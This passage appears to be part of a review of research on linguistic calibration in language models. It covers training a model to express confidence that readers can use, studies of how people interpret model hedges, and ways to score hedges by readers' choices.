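Band, Li and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). A user asks a model for a paragraph, such as a clinical note about a patient. The paragraph later helps her answer a question, such as what illness the patient has, and she gives each possible answer a probability. The model is linguistically calibrated for her if those probabilities are calibrated.

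The definition works for long answers because a reader's forecast on one question has a definite probability and a definite outcome. A paragraph may make ten claims with ten different confidence phrases, so it has no single level of confidence and is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. For a single claim with a single phrase, the definition reduces to the one that Mielke and colleagues used for short replies. But under this definition calibration depends on the reader as well as the model, so the same paragraph can be calibrated for one person and not for another.

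Band and colleagues justify the definition by its effect on decisions, using a theorem that Shengjia Zhao and others proved in 2021. Suppose a reader loses 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.3 points for saying "I don't know", and nothing for a right answer. She should answer whenever her forecast for the best answer is above 70%. If her forecasts are calibrated, she can calculate her average loss in advance, and she can't reduce it by switching to a threshold suited to a different penalty for saying "I don't know".

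This guarantee doesn't make the forecasts useful. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and its wording leads her to forecast 60% every time. She is calibrated, but she always declines and loses 0.3 points per question. Now suppose the wording leads her to forecast 90% for half of the answers and 30% for the rest, and both forecasts are calibrated. She would answer the first half and decline the others, and her average loss would fall to 0.2 points.

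### Training a model on readers' forecasts

Band and colleagues used the definition to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model that newer ones have since replaced. They first taught it to express confidence. For each of 10,000 questions, they generated eight paragraphs and had Claude 2 merge them into one that stated confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named the same book, the merged version might give that book a 75% chance. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

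The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a reader assigns to the right answer. Human readers would have been too slow, so Claude took their place, and two smaller models learned to imitate Claude. One lists the possible answers that a paragraph contains, and the other assigns each a probability.

The second model judges each answer separately, so its probabilities can add up to more than 1, and it could get the highest reward by giving every answer 100%. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of λ times the distance between the total and 1. When the total starts at 1, raising every probability by 1% of its value adds about 0.01 to the logarithm in the reward and 0.01λ to the penalty, so this inflation lowers the reward if λ is above 1. They prove that the reward is then strictly proper.

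Using a simulated reader raises two problems that also arise when translating phrases into numbers. The simulated reader may interpret phrases differently from people, and its interpretation may depend on whether the statement is true, as Belem and colleagues found. Band and colleagues, however, instructed their simulated reader not to use prior knowledge.

They therefore tested the result on people, who read three paragraphs for each of 1,008 trivia questions. The table compares the trained model with a version they trained only to be accurate. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

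| Training of Llama 2 7B | ECE, people, TriviaQA | ECE, Claude, TriviaQA | ECE, Claude, SciQ | ECE, Claude, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 0.404 | 0.367 | 0.439 | 0.620 |
| On merged paragraphs | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.313 | 0.389 |
| On merged paragraphs, then on forecasts | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.213 | 0.342 |

The training hardly changed accuracy, which with human readers was 59.6% for the accuracy-only version and 60.1% for the fully trained one. The improvement in calibration carried over to new subjects, although the model remained far too confident about biomedicine.

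The first row may overstate the improvement in ordinary use. A reader gets an ECE of 0.404 by treating every answer as certain when 59.6% are right. The people in this test came close to doing that because they were told to read literally and ignore their own knowledge. For Claude, the researchers set confidence in the plain paragraphs to 100%. A reader who knew that the model was right about 60% of the time could have reached an ECE near zero by forecasting 60% for every answer. The researchers' plots of forecasts against accuracy are better evidence, because they show that readers of the trained model used a wide range of forecasts and that accuracy rose with them.

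The readers were also highly selected. Of 117 people who took a first test, 32 passed, and the 15 of them who did best on a longer test went on to the main task. The researchers later removed five whose answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's. Both tests used paragraphs with an unambiguous reading, and many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, such as "I estimate there is a 75% chance it is 'Treasure Island'". The experiment therefore shows that careful readers can take calibrated numbers from a paragraph, but it gives only weak evidence about how people read "probably" or "I think". Band and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest fitting phrases to particular groups of readers.

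*LACIE* (2024) takes a similar approach, using another language model, Mistral 7B, as a listener that accepts or rejects answers. The speaker learns from pairs of answers ranked partly by whether they are correct. Calibration improved substantially, but the ECE and AUROC both come from the listener's probabilities, so they show mainly that the speaker learned to communicate with that listener.

### What people think a model knows

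Most users have not been told to read a model's words literally. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how such readers judge ordinary answers. According to UC Irvine (2025), the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its 301 US participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

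The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence. They measured that confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to answer letters or, for trivia, to the word "true" when asked to check an answer. It separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The 122 participants who read the default explanations did little better than chance, scoring 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59 for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o respectively. They were also much less well calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

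Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions. To cover every level of confidence, the researchers chose questions on which each model's confidence was spread fairly evenly. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its exam questions right, and PaLM 2 got 50%. Participants who expected a more typical mix of questions had reason to expect better answers. The difference in AUROC is harder to explain this way, because models and people judged the same questions.

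In a second experiment, 179 other participants saw explanations of three different lengths, each containing the phrase "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates clearly rose with each step up in stated confidence. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, even though they didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 for a single sentence with only the phrase and the answer.

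The phrases in this experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of relating them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. In these cases, calibration and discrimination were both better than with the default explanations for all three models. The benefit might be larger in practice, since participants who saw so many uninformative hedges had little reason to trust any of them.

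Participants also chose their own answer to each exam question, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved participants' forecasts but not the accuracy of their answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which other answer is right. If they had been free to look things up, the same phrases might have helped them a lot.

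### Different readers and persuasive styles

A score based on forecasts varies with the reader, even when the wording stays the same. Someone who already knows the bridge opened in 1932 will forecast nearly 100% after reading "possibly 1932". *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). If that ratio applies to one step on the five-point confidence scale, being one step more confident would lower a 50% chance of adopting the AI's answer to 37%.

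*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a high risk of overreliance on overconfident answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. It argues that developers need to adapt confidence phrases to each language.

An evaluator can separate the effect of a phrase from the reader's own knowledge by showing randomly chosen groups the same answers with different phrases, as Steyvers and colleagues did. The difference between the groups' scores measures how much the phrases matter for that population, but the result could differ for another.

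Persuasion is harder to handle because it can improve a score without helping readers tell which answers are right. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and distrustful readers forecast 50% for all of them. Their Brier score is 0.25. If a more assured style raises every forecast to 60%, the score improves to 0.24 and the ECE falls from 0.10 to zero. If the style raises every forecast to 90%, the score worsens to 0.33. The AUROC is 0.5 in all three cases, so an evaluator who reports it alongside the Brier score can tell persuasion from information.

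Some evidence suggests that people respond to such cues more than to the quality of the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 0.25 points higher when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low, but only 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

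Asking readers for percentages also makes the philosophical objections apply to the reader instead of the speaker. If Holton is right, for example, a reader who types "70%" isn't reporting a degree of belief.

### Scoring choices instead of forecasts

The best reply is to observe what readers choose instead of asking them for probabilities. Suppose a reader can act on an answer at once or check it first. Checking always reveals the truth but loses the reader 1 point, and acting on a wrong answer loses more. The evaluator adds up the points lost, whether the reader has a credence or just follows a rule such as "look up anything with a hedge in it".

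The model described earlier got 12 of its 60 unhedged answers and 20 of its 40 hedged answers wrong. The table gives the total cost of three ways of responding to those answers.

| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Never check | Always check | Check only hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 48 | 100 | 58 |
| 4 | 128 | 100 | 88 |
| 10 | 320 | 100 | 160 |

The hedges are useful only when the penalty for a mistake is between 2 and 5 points. Below 2, even hedged answers aren't worth checking, and above 5, unhedged answers need checking too. At a penalty of 4, checking only the hedged answers saves 12 points compared with checking every answer, which is the best strategy without hedges.

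The method also shows whether a poor result comes from the wording or from the reader. When the penalty for a mistake is 4 points, readers who ignore the hedges and never check lose 128 points, while readers who made the best use of the same wording would lose 88. The 40-point difference comes from how readers use the hedges. An evaluator comparing two models should report both totals, because a model can choose its hedges well and still have readers who ignore them.

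This method still needs numbers for the losses, much as a payoff table for the speaker needs cutpoints. But the losses depend on the world rather than on anyone's state of mind, and an evaluator can sometimes measure them, for example in minutes spent checking. Where she can't, she can repeat the calculation with several values and see whether the same model scores best each time.

Weighing how bad each outcome is also helps evaluators avoid treating less reliance as an improvement in itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions into four kinds: following right advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding right advice. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 70. People who follow it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, make 66 right decisions, 63 by following right advice and 3 by overriding wrong advice. If the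 AI hedges everything and they follow it only 60% of the time, overreliance falls, with wrong advice followed 18 times instead of 27, but they make only 42 + 12 = 54 right decisions.

Experiments that track choices have found effects that forecasts alone would miss. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people an AI's uncertainty about its answers. When uncertainty was marked on individual tokens (words or parts of words), people agreed with the AI more often but got no better at detecting its errors. When it was marked on relations, they clicked fewer links and searched the web less, but didn't agree with the AI more. A risk raised in the paper is that people may rely on the uncertainty information instead of checking. Less checking would be a benefit if the answers they stopped checking were mostly right, so click counts don't show whether the display helped.

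Choices in an experiment may also differ from choices in ordinary life, where mistakes have real consequences and people often act long after reading an answer. People in the experiments by Malt and colleagues ignored "probably" when they drew further conclusions, so a test that ends when the reader closes the page may overstate the effect of a phrase. Records of real conversations don't fill this gap because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, they show what users write next but mostly not what users believe or later decide. An evaluator can count how often people ask a follow-up question after a hedge, but to score the hedge by its consequences, she has to find out what those people went on to do.
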